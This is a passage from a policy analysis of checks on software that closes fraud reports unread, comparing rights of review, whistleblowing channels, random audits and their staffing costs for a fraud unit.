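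A fraud unit could extend the right of review to every closed report. If software closed the report, the review would be the first time anyone had read it, so the letter to the sender should say so and invite them to add missing details. The unit would also have to act quickly, because shops and landlords often overwrite CCTV within weeks and fraudsters move stolen money even sooner.

German taxpayers have a broader right of this kind. They normally have a month to object to an assessment, and the tax office must then re-examine the whole matter, even if no official looked at the return the first time. The procedure works well for people who have been charged too much, but it does nothing about mistakes in a taxpayer's favour, which made up nearly all the money in the Rhineland-Palatinate audit.

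The extra work depends on how many people ask for a review. If 1% of the 7,000 asked, staff would have 70 more reports to read each month. If 10% asked, they would have 700 more, or 35 per investigator. People who are confident, fluent or angry are more likely to write back than people who are ashamed of having been deceived. A right to review could therefore move staff time towards victims who already find it easier to get help, unless the unit also rings some of those who don't ask.

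Such a right gives the man an explanation and some influence over his own case, but it gives managers only patchy knowledge, and later victims of the same landlord cannot use it. Organisations can sometimes act for these later victims. Since 2018, designated charities and other bodies in England and Wales have been able to make a "super-complaint" about a feature of policing that harms the public, without having to present a particular victim. A consumer or victims' group with that status could challenge a threshold directly.

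Prosecutors in England and Wales publish how many of their decisions they overturn on review. A lawyer has read the file in those cases, so the figures are of little use for predicting what people would find in reports that a machine closed and nobody has opened. No one seems to have evaluated a right of review specifically for reports closed by a machine.

### Channels for staff warnings

An investigator who reports that the model is dropping good cases might lose their job, as Sullivan did at Rabobank after raising her concerns. Congress has since strengthened protection for people who report money laundering failures. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 created rewards of 10% to 30% of the penalties collected in large cases. A 2019 EU directive requires organisations with 50 or more workers to set up internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within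 three months.

British banks must also appoint a non-executive director as a "whistleblowers' champion". Senior managers can be punished for interfering with whistleblowing. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. This is one of the clearest cases in which rules that hold named senior managers responsible have also supported a channel for their staff.

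These laws don't fully cover machine closure. British employment law protects a worker who reports a crime, a breach of a legal duty or one of a few other listed wrongs. A threshold that closes a fifth of the solvable reports may be unwise but legal, and an investigator who complained about it might have no protection. The unit could fill that gap with its own rule that nobody will be penalised for reporting a suspected false closure in good faith.

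Aviation offers a model for this less dramatic kind of warning. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Reporting a problem is an ordinary part of the job in aviation and does not require accusing anyone. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens.

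That limitation would be greater in the fraud unit, because an investigator, unlike a pilot in a near miss, is not present when a case is closed. A channel costs little to run, but investigating each warning is expensive, and staff will stop sending warnings if nothing happens. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a warning channel for cases that software closed.

### What the checks would cost the fraud unit

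Suppose the fraud unit sends 140 randomly selected closures a month for full examination and receives 70 requests for review. Together, these take up the time of 1.4 investigators. If the unit cannot hire anyone, it has to make room for them by raising the threshold and giving up 210 reports with higher scores, so the number of unread reports stays at 7,000.

If 3% of the reports just above the old threshold would have produced a result, compared with 1% of the reviewed closures, the unit solves about four fewer cases a month, at the expense of four other victims. In return, it learns roughly how many solvable reports it is losing, and can answer the man. The loss would be justified if the review led to one repair as useful as making the software read the description box, but hard to justify if reviewers treated the random cases as the Rhineland-Palatinate tax offices did.

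| Design | Failure it addresses | What it provides | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full random review** | Nobody knows how many closures are wrong | Knowledge, for managers | Hurried reviews give false reassurance | The Kent trial measured losses, while German audits found poor reviews |
| **Sign-off, second readers or test cases** | Reviewers miss mistakes | Knowledge of how reliable the reviews are | Supervisors may sign without reading | Some German states use sign-off or second readers, with no published comparison |
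| **Exempting a type of case** | The software lacks the information to decide | Knowledge and control, for staff | Staff must handle every such case | Saxon auditors considered it inefficient |
| **Named senior manager** | No one with power has to answer | A duty to explain, backed by penalties | The manager may still not know what was lost | A few penalties, but no test of its effect on closures |
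| **Truthful closure record** | Nobody can reconstruct or find unread cases | Material for an explanation | Useless if nobody consults it | Houston's code, but no evaluation |
| **Power to reopen** | Staff find a link and cannot act on it | Control, for investigators | Works only for cases that leave links | Some reopened cases solved in Kent, but no comparison |
| **Right to a review** | The affected person gets no answer | An explanation, and some control for that person | Later victims cannot use it | Existing schemes mostly cover decisions by people |
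| **Protected warnings** | Managers ignore or punish bad news | Knowledge, for managers | Staff see only what they find by chance | Used in banking and aviation, but not evaluated for machine closure |
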